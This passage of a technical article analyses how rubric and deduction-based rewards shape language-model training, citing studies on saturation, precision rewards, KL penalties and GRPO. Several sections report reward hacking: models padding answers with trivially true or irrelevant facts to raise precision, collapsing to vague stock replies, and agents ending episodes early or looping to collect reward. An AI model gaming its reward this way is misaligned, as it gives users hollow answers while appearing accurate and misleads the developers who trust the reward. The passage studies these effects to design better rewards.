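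*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps negative totals and puts every rubric's score on a scale from −1 to 1 by dividing the net points by C or D, whichever is larger. For the council's rubric, this gives the same scores as HealthBench's rule. The two rules differ when the penalties outweigh the credits. With 10 credits and 20 penalty points, the worst possible answer scores −2 under HealthBench's rule and −1 under *EvoRubric*'s. The limit is useful because *EvoRubric* averages the scores from several rubrics, and a single harsh one could otherwise dominate the average. But dividing by the larger total also means that a perfect answer in this example scores only 0.5.

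The formulas differ most clearly when a rubric contains only penalties. HealthBench's rule fails because it would divide by zero. Guan and colleagues' rule gives a faultless answer 0, while the rule that credits avoided penalties gives it 1. This last rule then amounts to deduction scoring, so an empty page gets full marks.

The harshest penalty is a veto, as used in Tian, Li and colleagues' *V-Rubrics* (2026). The model answers questions about images, where one invented object or misread chart value can make the whole answer worthless. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 352,938 rubric items for 50,248 examples. An answer earns credit only for what it contains, not for avoiding pitfalls. If the judge confirms a single pitfall, the answer loses all its rubric credit and the separate credit for a correct final answer.

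With a veto, the council's rubric would take away all 12 of Text B's credits for its wrong figure, instead of 6, leaving it with a score of 0, the same as Text A and the empty page. An otherwise perfect answer with the same wrong figure would lose all 20, so the penalty is largest for the answers that get the most right. That may be reasonable for reading a chart, but in a long report with dozens of claims, a veto would make it risky to say anything specific, unless the rubric reserved it for errors that make the report useless.

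Vetoes also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes on scores. If a judge wrongly confirmed a violation in 3 of every 100 checks, and each rubric had two pitfalls, about 6 in 100 faultless answers would score zero.

The results don't show whether the veto helps, because none of the comparisons changes the veto alone. A model trained only on whether its final answer was correct averaged 66.25 on the benchmarks. Adding the rubric score raised this to 67.74, and giving each item's credit only to the part of the answer that earned it raised it to 68.04.

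### When every answer meets an item

Rubrics can also hit a ceiling. An item is saturated when every sampled answer meets it. Because it then adds the same amount to every score, subtracting the group average removes its contribution. The item may still describe something essential, but it can no longer be used to distinguish between the answers.

This happens well before the model has mastered the item. If a model meets an item 90% of the time and its answers are independent, all eight answers in a group will meet it 43% of the time. At 95%, the figure is 66%. As the model improves, more items drop out this way, and the best answers tie more often.

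Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why ties among the best answers are so damaging. Training with a KL penalty of strength β ideally multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(reward / β). If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best tenth of the model's original answers gets 63% of the new probability, and the worst half gets less than 1%. Mistakes in ranking the best answers therefore affect most of what the trained model writes, while mistakes in ranking poor answers hardly matter because the model will rarely write them.

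A tie at the top limits what training can achieve. If the best 40% of the original answers all get full marks, training cannot favour the excellent ones over the merely good ones. Even if training continues until every answer gets full marks, the average answer will only reach about the 80th percentile of the original ones, the middle of the tied group.

*Chasing the Tail* addresses this problem by refining the rubrics before training begins. GPT-4.1 first wrote a list of yes-or-no items for each prompt. It then compared two answers from stronger models and added or refined items to capture the differences between them. In the repeated version, each round used the current rubric to score a pool of answers, and GPT-4.1 compared the top two to revise the rubric again. For one medical prompt, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added an item requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis,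 which only one of them met.

The team compared rubrics refined on good answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with rubrics refined on great answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last version used great answers from a wider range of models. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each version of the rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model.

| Rubric | Correct rankings, strong answers | Correct rankings, weaker answers | Wins after training, general prompts | HealthBench score after medical training |
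|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 0.335 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 0.351 |

Comparing great answers most improved the ranking of strong answers, where the initial rubric was weakest. Even the refined rubrics ranked fewer than half of the strong pairs correctly, but ties counted as failures, so the rubrics didn't necessarily do worse than guessing. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, a deliberate choice that kept differences in taste out of the experiment. But that choice makes the wins weaker evidence of general quality than the HealthBench scores, which also rose and are based on physicians' criteria.

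Even a rubric refined before training can stop distinguishing between outputs as the model improves. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore replace items during training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write video scripts, sampling eight scripts for each request. When all eight got full credit on an item, GPT-5.4 could replace it with one on which the scripts still differed. It replaced up to three items at a time and left the others unchanged. The judge then scored the same eight scripts on the new items before the model learned from those scripts.

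In one case, all eight scripts contained everything the user had requested. The new item covered whether the story explained its events. A script whose ending accounted for the earlier clues kept full credit. Another got zero because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

The team compared new items that rewarded a desired quality, new items that gave full credit for avoiding an observed flaw, and a mix of the two. The first column of figures below gives average script quality on twelve separate, fixed criteria. The second shows how often the new items gave the eight scripts different scores. The last shows how often new items that had left room for improvement were saturated when the model received the same request again.

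| Items used in training | Script quality, 0–100 | New items separate the scripts | Saturated again later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 71.98 | – | – |
| New items reward qualities | 73.96 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| Mixed | 74.63 | 76.4% | 36.3% |
| New items target flaws | 75.80 | 78.2% | 24.5% |

Scripts from the flaw-targeting version scored 3.82 points higher than those from the fixed rubric. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new items and scored the final scripts, but human judges also favored the flaw-targeting version. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. A majority preferred the flaw-targeting script in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric script in 13, with no clear winner in nine.

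This seems to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that pitfalls made no difference. The most likely explanation is that their rubric writer had to anticipate mistakes, while GPT-5.4 could identify flaws in the current scripts. This is a guess, since the two studies used different tasks and models, but it fits Gunjal and colleagues' account of why pitfalls are hard to write.

The flaw items in *RARE* also give credit for avoiding flaws, so an empty script would earn credit on all of them. This does little harm because other items in the same rubric require content. Every initial rubric included a check on how much content the script had.

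Changing a rubric during training does not always help. *RARE* adapted two earlier methods of this kind to the same task, and both scored below the corresponding fixed rubrics (71.61 against 72.81, and 70.37 against 71.98). This may be because these methods can also change or drop items that still separate the answers.

Guan and colleagues have the model write new rubric items for itself. For each prompt, it writes eight answers, then four sets of items that might distinguish them. A frozen copy of the original model rejects items that are false, unsupported or redundant. The system stores up to ten of the new items for the next time the prompt comes up and removes those that have become saturated. One initial rubric, for a question about storing insulin, gave credit for saying that opened insulin generally keeps for up to 28 days. After comparing the answers, the model added an item for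 giving the storage times of different types, since some keep for 56 days.

Across five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science, this raised the average score from 52.90 with fixed rubrics to 56.28 for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 59.05 to 61.13 for a 14-billion-parameter model. The main risk is that the model will train on bad items it has invented. Three annotators checked the stored items for 20 medical prompts. In the smaller model's collection, the share of invalid items rose from 1.1% after the first pass through the training data to 5.1% after the fourth. Without the frozen copy to screen items, that share reached 39.1%.

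Another way to break ties is to add a score that doesn't depend on the items. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) have GPT-5 write each rubric from the prompt alone, then keep the rubric fixed. They ask for items that separate broadly acceptable answers from one another, and they allow half credit for partly meeting an item. A judge also rates the whole answer from 0 to 10. If a prompt sets exact requirements, such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase, a small program checks them. The team rescales all these scores to a range of 0 to 1 and averages them.

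On RewardBench v2, which tests whether a scoring method prefers better answers, the rubric alone scored 77.0 and the overall rating alone scored 80.0. Together they scored 84.7, and adding the programs raised the score to 85.1. The overall rating helped much less in training. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.3 on three benchmarks before training, 47.2 after training on the rubric alone, 47.8 with the overall rating added, and 49.9 with the programs as well. The team gradually reduced the weight of the overall rating during training.

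The programs can also give credit to an empty answer. Suppose the only exact requirement is a limit of 200 words. An empty answer passes that check and gets zero from both the rubric and the judge, so its three scores average 0.33. A useful answer of 230 words fails the check and gets 0.5 from both the rubric and the judge, so it also averages 0.33.

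## Why a reward made only of deductions favours saying less

If a reward consists only of deductions, a model can lose points for what it writes but never earn them, so the safest answer is an empty one. How much less a trained model writes depends on how the scorer normalises the deductions and how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

### One claim at a time

Suppose an answer is nearly finished and the model could add one more claim, which is true with probability p. A false claim costs c points and a true one earns nothing. Adding the claim therefore changes the expected reward by

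p × 0 − (1 − p) × c = −(1 − p)c

When a reward is made only of deductions for errors, adding a claim never raises the expected reward, and leaves it unchanged only if the claim is certain to be true, so no answer has a higher expected reward than an empty one.

Training with this reward favours saying less even if the model doesn't estimate p or do this calculation. If dates lose points on average, for example, answers with dates will get lower rewards on average than answers without them, and training will make dates rarer.

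Now let a true claim earn b points. The expected change becomes pb − (1 − p)c, which is positive when

p > c / (b + c)

This is the inclusion threshold, which was one third in the rubric for cancer care. With b = 1 and c = 5, the usual deduction for a major error, the threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83. The table applies both rules to five possible claims.

| Probability that the claim is true | Expected change, deductions only | Expected change, 1 point per true claim |
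|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.05 | +0.94 |
| 0.95 | −0.25 | +0.70 |
| 0.90 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| 0.80 | −1.00 | −0.20 |
| 0.70 | −1.50 | −0.80 |

With deductions alone, an answer that makes all five claims loses 3.3 points on average, and the highest-scoring answer makes none of them. With the credit, the highest-scoring answer makes the first three and earns 2.04 points.

With a credit of 1 point, the confidence threshold for making a claim is 0.5 if a mistake would be minor and 0.96 if it would be critical. A model trained this way would guess freely where mistakes are minor and hold back where they are critical, roughly as a sensible adviser does.

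Deductions also reward accuracy. If a false claim loses 5 points, a model that raises a claim's probability of being correct from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts its expected loss from 1 point to 0.25. But omitting the claim cuts the loss to zero. Any model can already do that, while getting more facts right may require knowledge it doesn't have.

### Dividing by claims or by words

Developers who train models to be factual often use factual precision instead of a total. This is the ratio F/T, where T is the number of checkable claims in a text and F is the number that evidence supports. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that one correct fact earns the same perfect precision as 50 correct facts, although the single fact is far easier to produce. Even if each of the 50 had an independent 99% chance of being right, all of them would be right only about 60%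 of the time.

They use a smoothed version, F/(T + 1), to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. The extra 1 also changes the incentive. Here are the expected scores for the same five claims, added in order from the surest to the least sure:

| Claims included | Precision, F/T | Smoothed precision, F/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | undefined | 0 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.647 |
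| 3 | 0.947 | 0.710 |
| 4 | 0.910 | 0.728 |
| 5 | 0.868 | 0.723 |

Plain precision is an average, so adding a claim raises it only if the claim is surer than the average of those already there. The best answer is the single surest claim. Under the smoothed form, another claim changes the score from F/(T + 1) to (F + p)/(T + 2), which is an increase whenever

p > F / (T + 1)

where F is the expected number of supported claims so far. The fourth claim, at 0.8, beats the current score of 0.710 and is worth including. The fifth, at 0.7, falls short of 0.728.

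In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) also point out that, at a fixed precision, this reward's smoothed score rises with the number of claims. But each extra claim soon adds little. If every claim has a 90% chance of being true, one claim scores 0.45, ten score 0.82 and fifty score 0.88, so the last forty claims together add only 0.06.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore add a separate credit for detail, λ × log(1 + F), where F is the number of supported claims and λ is a weight that the developer picks. With λ at 0.1, the fifth claim in the table would add about 0.014 in credit and lower smoothed precision by only 0.005, so it would now be worth including.

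An error rate per 100 words works differently again, because words that carry no risk can lower it. A new claim improves the rate if its expected penalty per word is smaller than that of the text so far. Suppose each of the five claims takes 20 words and a false one costs 5 points. An answer with all five has an expected penalty of 3.3 points per 100 words, for a score of 96.7. The writer can raise this by cutting or by padding:

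- Keeping only the surest claim leaves 20 words and a score of 99.75.
- Keeping all five claims and adding 400 words of safe generalities gives 500 words and a score of 99.34.
- With 1,220 words of generalities, the padded answer catches up with the single claim.

A reward based on an error rate can therefore make answers both longer and emptier. In the bus example, a raw total of deductions favours Text C, the 20-word non-answer, while an error rate makes a text like Text A just as attractive.

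Padding can also raise precision when the added sentences count as claims. An answer with eight true claims and two false ones has a precision of 0.8, and adding ten obvious truths would raise it to 0.9. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports that models exploited a precision reward this way, with correct but irrelevant information and trivially true high-level statements. Credit for detail doesn't prevent this. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers added a third reward term, in which a judge compares the answer with one from a reference model.

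### Why training may stop short of silence

The sums so far show which answer has the highest reward, but training with a KL penalty doesn't simply move the model to that answer. Its ideal result is the starting model with each answer's probability reweighted by e^(reward / β). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the training objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the model and this reweighted version. The divergence is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when they match.

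The new odds between any two answers are the old odds multiplied by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. If neither answer has errors, the difference is zero and the odds don't change. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never curse. The ideal version drops every text that contains a curse and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts the same.

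An all-or-nothing reward, which gives 1 to an error-free answer and 0 to any other, works the same way. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an error-free answer over one with an error by about 22,000, so the trained model is in effect the old model with the faulty answers filtered out. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that this filtered model is the exact limit as β approaches zero.

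Filtering still shortens the average answer, because short answers are more often free of errors. Suppose a model writes answers of three lengths, and every claim independently has a 95% chance of being true:

| Claims in the answer | Share before training | Chance of no errors | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 36% | 40% |
| 5 | 35% | 77% | 51% |
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 9% |

The average falls from 13.8 claims to 10.7, so the answers clearly lose detail but are still far from empty. A model that never wrote empty answers before training would not write them afterwards.

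This result assumes that the model can learn to keep the correct versions of a claim and drop the false ones. On a new question, it often can't distinguish them. Suppose a model includes a certain date in half of its answers, gets it right nine times in ten, and loses 5 points for a wrong one. If it can distinguish the wrong dates, it removes only those. Otherwise, it can only change how often it gives a date. Including a date then loses 0.5 points on average, and training multiplies the odds of including one by e^(−0.5 / β).

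| KL strength, β | Answers with a date, if the model can spot wrong dates | Answers with a date, if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 49% |
| 1 | 47% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0.7% |

With a weak penalty, the second model almost stops giving the date, although it was right 90% of the time. Whether deductions lead a model to leave claims out therefore depends heavily on how well it can distinguish its correct claims from its incorrect ones.

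Dymetman describes a related problem, which is that real models can't represent every distribution and may be unable to match the filtered model. In his toy example, a text is a string of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and it is valid if the first symbol equals the last. Nine of the 27 possible strings are valid. He trained a model that chose each symbol based only on the one before it, so it had no direct way of matching the last symbol to the first. With β at 0.2, it wrote 000, 111 or 222 97% of the time. With β at 0.1, it wrote 000 alone 97% of the time. The filtered model would have given about half of its probability to the six valid strings other than 000, 111 and 222, which the trained model rarely wrote at either setting.

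For written answers, the counterpart of 000 would be a stock reply that is safe whatever the question, such as Text C's remark that the answer depends on local circumstances. A model can learn such a reply much more easily than which of its detailed answers are right. Dymetman presents the collapse as a tendency, not a theorem, but Chen, Asai and colleagues observed something similar. Their reward is all-or-nothing, and they instruct the judge not to count missing information as an error. The model wrote overly short, uninformative answers with β at 0.001 but stayed informative with β at 0.003. In theory, both values are so small that the optimum is practically the filtered model, so the difference must come from how training proceeds.

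### No push beyond an error-free answer

Deductions also can't make an error-free answer better. GRPO, the training method used in most of the rubric studies, relies on each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The three bus answers have deduction scores of 100, 98.4 and 100, so Texts A and C each get an advantage of +0.71 and Text B gets −1.41. These advantages would be the same if Text B had scored 50, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. A few small slips in Text B, the only useful answer, therefore lower its advantage as much as a page of falsehoods would.

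Suppose the model then writes Text D, which has all of Text B's findings and none of its errors. In a group with Texts A and C, all three score 100. Each reward equals the average, so all three advantages are zero (strictly 0/0, which training programs treat as zero), and training does not make Text D more probable. Text D gets a positive advantage only when its group includes a faulty answer, and the bland answers in that group get the same advantage.

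*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for mathematical reasoning, reports that such groups become more common as a model improves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls them silent groups. A saturated rubric item has the same problem, but here the item is the entire reward.

*DAPO* addresses this by discarding groups whose answers all get the same score and sampling until the batch is full of groups with both right and wrong answers. Adding this step to the system's other improvements raised its score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. Discarding groups would not help Text D, because the only groups left would be those in which some answers contain errors. Training would still teach the model to avoid mistakes but would never compare two faultless answers. Measuring every reward against a fixed number instead of the group average would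 produce an update, but it would reinforce Texts A, C and D equally.

A KL penalty doesn't push the model towards better writing either. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that if every answer the starting model can write already succeeds, the best model under the penalty is the starting model. A model that starts out accurate but dull would therefore stay dull.

### Agents that end the episode early

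Researchers who train agents in simulated worlds encountered this incentive years before anyone scored long answers by their errors. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the agent's steps from the expert's, and the agent's reward for each step depends on how expert-like the discriminator rates it.

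Some versions of this reward can only be negative. Once the episode ends, for instance because a simulated robot falls over, the agent in effect receives a reward of zero. Since every further step would lose points, the agent scores highest by ending the episode as soon as it can. Another common version can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents then often finished early instead of imitating the expert.

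Rewards that can only be positive cause the opposite fault. In one small example, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. An agent that returns to the first state once before continuing collects about 1.06 points, compared with the expert's 0.77, because it is rewarded twice for the same expert-like step. In another test, the team gave a simulated one-legged robot the same positive reward for every step. With no expert to copy, it still reached about a third of the expert's performance, since staying upright was enough to keep collecting reward.

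If each claim is a step and the episode ends with the text, a writer learns to stop early when all rewards are negative and to ramble when they are all positive. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the problem by having the agent learn a reward for the state after the end, instead of leaving it at zero. The simplest equivalent for text would be a fixed penalty for an empty answer. This would help only a little, because the writer could avoid the penalty with a single safe claim, and each further claim would again only risk losing points. To get a detailed answer, the scorer has to deduct points for each important thing that is missing, which amounts to using a rubric.

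### Mathematics models trained only on their mistakes

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict all this. A model trained using only its wrong answers got much better at mathematics. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote eight solutions to each of 7,500 problems. In the negative-only version, each wrong solution received −1 and the correct ones were not used in training. The table shows results on a separate set of problems.

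| Solutions used in training | Correct on one try | Correct at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Wrong only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Correct only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Both, with a standard method (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Penalizing mistakes worked as well as almost any other method on a single try and preserved the variety of solutions across 256 tries, while training only on correct solutions reduced it.

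Zhu and colleagues explain this by looking at single words. Training changes the model only when it produces a wrong solution. For each word in that solution, training lowers the word's score and raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, so an alternative with a probability of 0.3 gets three times the boost of one with 0.1. The lost probability therefore goes mostly to outputs that were already fairly likely, which include the correct solution if the model is fairly good at mathematics.

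The same mechanism could slow a drift toward saying less in open-ended writing. If a model nearly always writes detailed answers, most of the probability taken from Text B would go to other detailed answers. GRPO behaves differently with deductions because it subtracts the group average, which gives a text with no penalty a positive advantage, as it did for Texts A and C. Zhu and colleagues had to switch off this kind of normalisation because it would have turned a batch of identical −1s into zeros.

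The more important difference is in what counts as a mistake. In mathematics, a checker looks for the correct final answer, so a blank page or a remark that the problem is complex gets −1 like any other failure. Let r, w and s be the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer. Answering then has the higher expected reward when

p > (s − w) / (r − w)

| Scheme | Right | Wrong | No answer | Answering pays if p exceeds |
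|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, wrong solutions only | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| KnowRL, as described by Amatya and colleagues | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deductions only, 5 points per error | 0 | −5 | 0 | 1 |

KnowRL is a training method for short factual questions that gives partial credit for declining to answer. In the last two rows, answering would be better than not answering only if the probability of being right exceeded 1, which is impossible. Zhu and colleagues' scheme also has only penalties, but it penalises not answering as much as a wrong answer, so even a wild guess scores better on average.

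An open-ended question such as the council's has no final answer to check, so a scorer that only marks errors doesn't penalise a response for saying nothing. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that their result applies to such questions. They name subjective tasks and finer-grained rewards as open questions, and they found that even in mathematics, performance declined noticeably when negative-only training continued for hundreds of updates. The version that also gave correct solutions a tenth of the usual weight did not have this problem.

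## What happened when models were trained on error-based rewards

Since 2023, several teams have trained models on error-based rewards and compared the models' writing before and after training. Some models gave shorter answers or stopped answering, as one would expect from a reward that only deducts for errors. Others stated more correct facts but strayed from the question. All of these rewards either gave credit for correct text or were combined with a KL penalty, so none of the experiments tested deductions alone.

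### Early experiments with answers and summaries

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, turned error marks directly into a reward. A small language model, T5-large, answered ambiguous factual questions given the relevant passages. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive wording, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. The team trained a separate reward model on each kind of mark. The relevance model gave each clause +1 if it found no error and −1 if it found one, and the factuality model did the same for each sentence. The completeness model gave the whole answer a single score. The team trained T5-large on the weighted sum of the three rewards, with weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

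Error-free text therefore earned points in this scheme. Adding a sentence raised the expected score if it had a better than 50% chance of passing the factuality check. Before this training, 73.5% of the model's sentences passed, so each sentence added about 0.24 points on average after weighting. If false sentences had lost the same number of points but correct ones had earned none, each sentence would have lowered the score by 0.13 on average. Only 51.4% of clauses passed the relevance check, so an extra clause added almost nothing to the relevance score.

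Wu and colleagues removed each reward in turn to see what it contributed:

| Rewards used in training | Average length | Relevant clauses | Factual sentences | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 96.7 | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 |
| All three | 101.8 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 |
| Without relevance | 179.3 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 |
| Without factuality | 78.1 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 |
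| Without completeness | 93.9 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 |

The relevance reward kept answers short. Without it, the model copied long stretches of the passages. In another test, raising the weight of relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened answers by nearly a third, but the share of factual sentences fell from 86% to 76%. The model had begun to answer directly instead of quoting the passages, and it made more mistakes when it did.

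Removing the completeness reward shortened answers by 8%, and removing the factuality reward shortened them by 23%. A reward built from error marks can therefore make answers longer if correct sentences earn points and the model has a safe source to copy from.

The reward in Roit, Ferret and colleagues' *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) was closer to a pure deduction. A classifier estimated the probability that an article supported its summary, and the reward was the logarithm of that probability. A summary that the classifier was sure about earned zero, and any doubt made the reward negative. A KL penalty kept the model near its starting behaviour. The team trained T5 models to write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, then had three raters judge each of 100 summaries per version. These are the results for the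 largest model, which has 11 billion parameters:

| Version | Faithful, by the classifier | Length in tokens | Supported, by raters | Salient, by raters | Concise, by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 63.9% | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 83.2% | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Weaker KL penalty | 94.7% | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

With the weaker penalty, summaries became 18% shorter, though that version also sampled words more randomly, which affects length. The models took more of their words from the article, 75% compared with 69%, but the copied stretches stayed very short.

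Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose classifier label had changed during training, usually from unfaithful to faithful. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a specific detail with a broader one. For example, two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth", and a summary about two people arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" now mentioned only the arrest. Each of these changes makes a false statement less likely but also makes the summary less informative.

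The raters still thought the trained models' summaries covered the important information better. One likely reason is that many of the lost details had been invented. The models had first learned from the opening sentences of BBC articles, which often contain facts that appear nowhere else in the article. Raters found that the rest of the article fully supported only 23.6% of these sentences. The summaries were also only one sentence long, so there was little to cut.

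The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, did much worse. Its summaries shrank to half the length of the reference summaries, even with the stronger KL penalty. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, so the KL penalty discourages them more strongly. If so, the penalty's protection depends on the starting model, and the same reward could do more damage to one that already tends to write vague summaries.

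### Training on precision

A model can drop or add more claims when it writes long answers to open questions. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on such questions in two stages. In the first, the model wrote ten answers to each question, writing out its reasoning before each one, and the team fine-tuned it on the most precise of the ten. Average precision across six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

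Picking the most precise of ten answers favours short ones even if every claim is equally likely to be true, because precision varies more when there are fewer claims. An answer with two claims may well reach 100% by luck, while one with fifty almost never will. The new format, which included written reasoning, may also have made answers less detailed.

In the second stage, the team tried several rewards for reinforcement learning. They measured usefulness by a win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. A win rate of 50% means no overall change. The original model made 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims per answer.

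Rewarding smoothed precision alone, F/(T + 1), raised precision to 69.7%. The model made fewer claims in total but more correct ones, with 30.0 supported and 10.1 unsupported. Detail increased in this test, although the paper's introduction warns that rewarding factuality alone leads to much shorter and less detailed answers. The win rate, however, fell to 43.5%.

The smoothing itself gave the model little incentive to add claims, because each extra one soon adds almost nothing to the reward. More probably, the model raised its precision by making true statements that were easy to make but less relevant to the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also interpret the low win rate this way.

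Results with the other rewards support this explanation. With a small credit for detail (λ = 0.01), precision rose further, to 74.5%, with 38.3 supported and 10.5 unsupported claims. But the win rate dropped to 36.9%, the lowest of all, and the team found more statements that were general and correct but irrelevant.

Replacing the credit for detail with one for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%. Precision was 68.1%, with 29.0 supported and 10.8 unsupported claims, so accuracy and detail were only slightly lower than with training on precision alone. The team chose this version as its main result.

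With both credits, precision was 67.1% and the model made 32.8 supported and 12.8 unsupported claims. Its win rate against the original model, as judged by GPT-4o, was 51.8%. Raising the credit for detail tenfold, to λ = 0.1, left precision almost unchanged at 67.0%. Supported claims rose to 44.2, almost twice as many as the original model made, and unsupported claims rose to 17.0, but the win rate fell to 45.7%.

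The recovery is less surprising because the relevance credit and the final test both compare the new answer with one from the original model. Different models judged the two comparisons, which guards against the quirks of one judge, but no people rated the answers.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They paired answers that differed greatly in precision but were within about 10% of each other in length, because the more precise answer would otherwise usually be shorter. Training on these pairs preserved detail, at 25.7 supported claims, and raised precision to 67.8%. But the win rate was only 37.8%, so controlling length did not keep the answers useful.

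Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, found a much clearer loss of detail. Their truthfulness reward averages the estimated probability that each claim is true. Like plain precision, it favours keeping only the most certain claims. To counter this, they built a checklist for each question from facts that the starting model could state and Wikipedia confirmed. The model earned credit for the share of the checklist its answer covered, and separate credit for getting those facts right.

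The team trained Qwen2.5-14B with different weights on these rewards. On LongWiki, a benchmark of questions based on Wikipedia, recall is the number of supported claims as a share of a 32-claim target, so an answer with 16 supported claims scores 50%. The win rates compare each trained model with the starting model on two other benchmarks, LongFact and Factory.

| Reward | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
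|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.5% | 66.1% | – | – |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Checklist and truthfulness, equal weight | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| Truthfulness and correctness, no credit for coverage | 67.9% | 43.4% | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% | 15.3% |

Training on truthfulness alone gave the highest precision but nearly halved recall. Recall fell almost as much in the model trained without credit for coverage, although its reward still favored getting the checklist facts right if it mentioned them. Giving coverage a quarter of the weight kept recall at its original level and still raised precision by almost 12 points.

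Every version also had a small reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length, so these can't explain the differences between the rows. The small quality reward did not prevent the loss of detail. On LongFact and Factory, however, the model trained on truthfulness alone kept its recall, but the judge still strongly preferred the starting model's answers on Factory.

Li and colleagues found the same trade-off when they started with a version of the model that had already learned to reason. When they rewarded it with FActScore, a measure of factual precision, its LongFact win rate was 29.6%. Adding credit for the number of claims raised the win rate to 70.3%. LongWiki recall rose from 47.2% to 61.6%, but precision fell from 64.7% to 56.8%.

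### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues came closest to testing a pure deduction reward with their binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. A model compares each answer with web pages and scores the answer 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Deleting a false claim can raise the score from 0 to 1 but padding can't, so the model being trained has no incentive to pad and still has one to be brief.

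On requests for biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The trained model therefore made about 16 fewer false claims on average. Chen, Asai and colleagues don't name the model behind these counts, but it was almost certainly Qwen3-8B, the larger of the two they trained, because the chat scores they report alongside the counts are that model's.

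This resembles the favourable case in theory, in which a model can recognise its false claims and remove only those. The task was easier in one respect because about seven in ten of the original claims in the biographies were false or unsupported. If 95% of a model's claims were already correct, a similar fall in the number of claims would remove many true ones.

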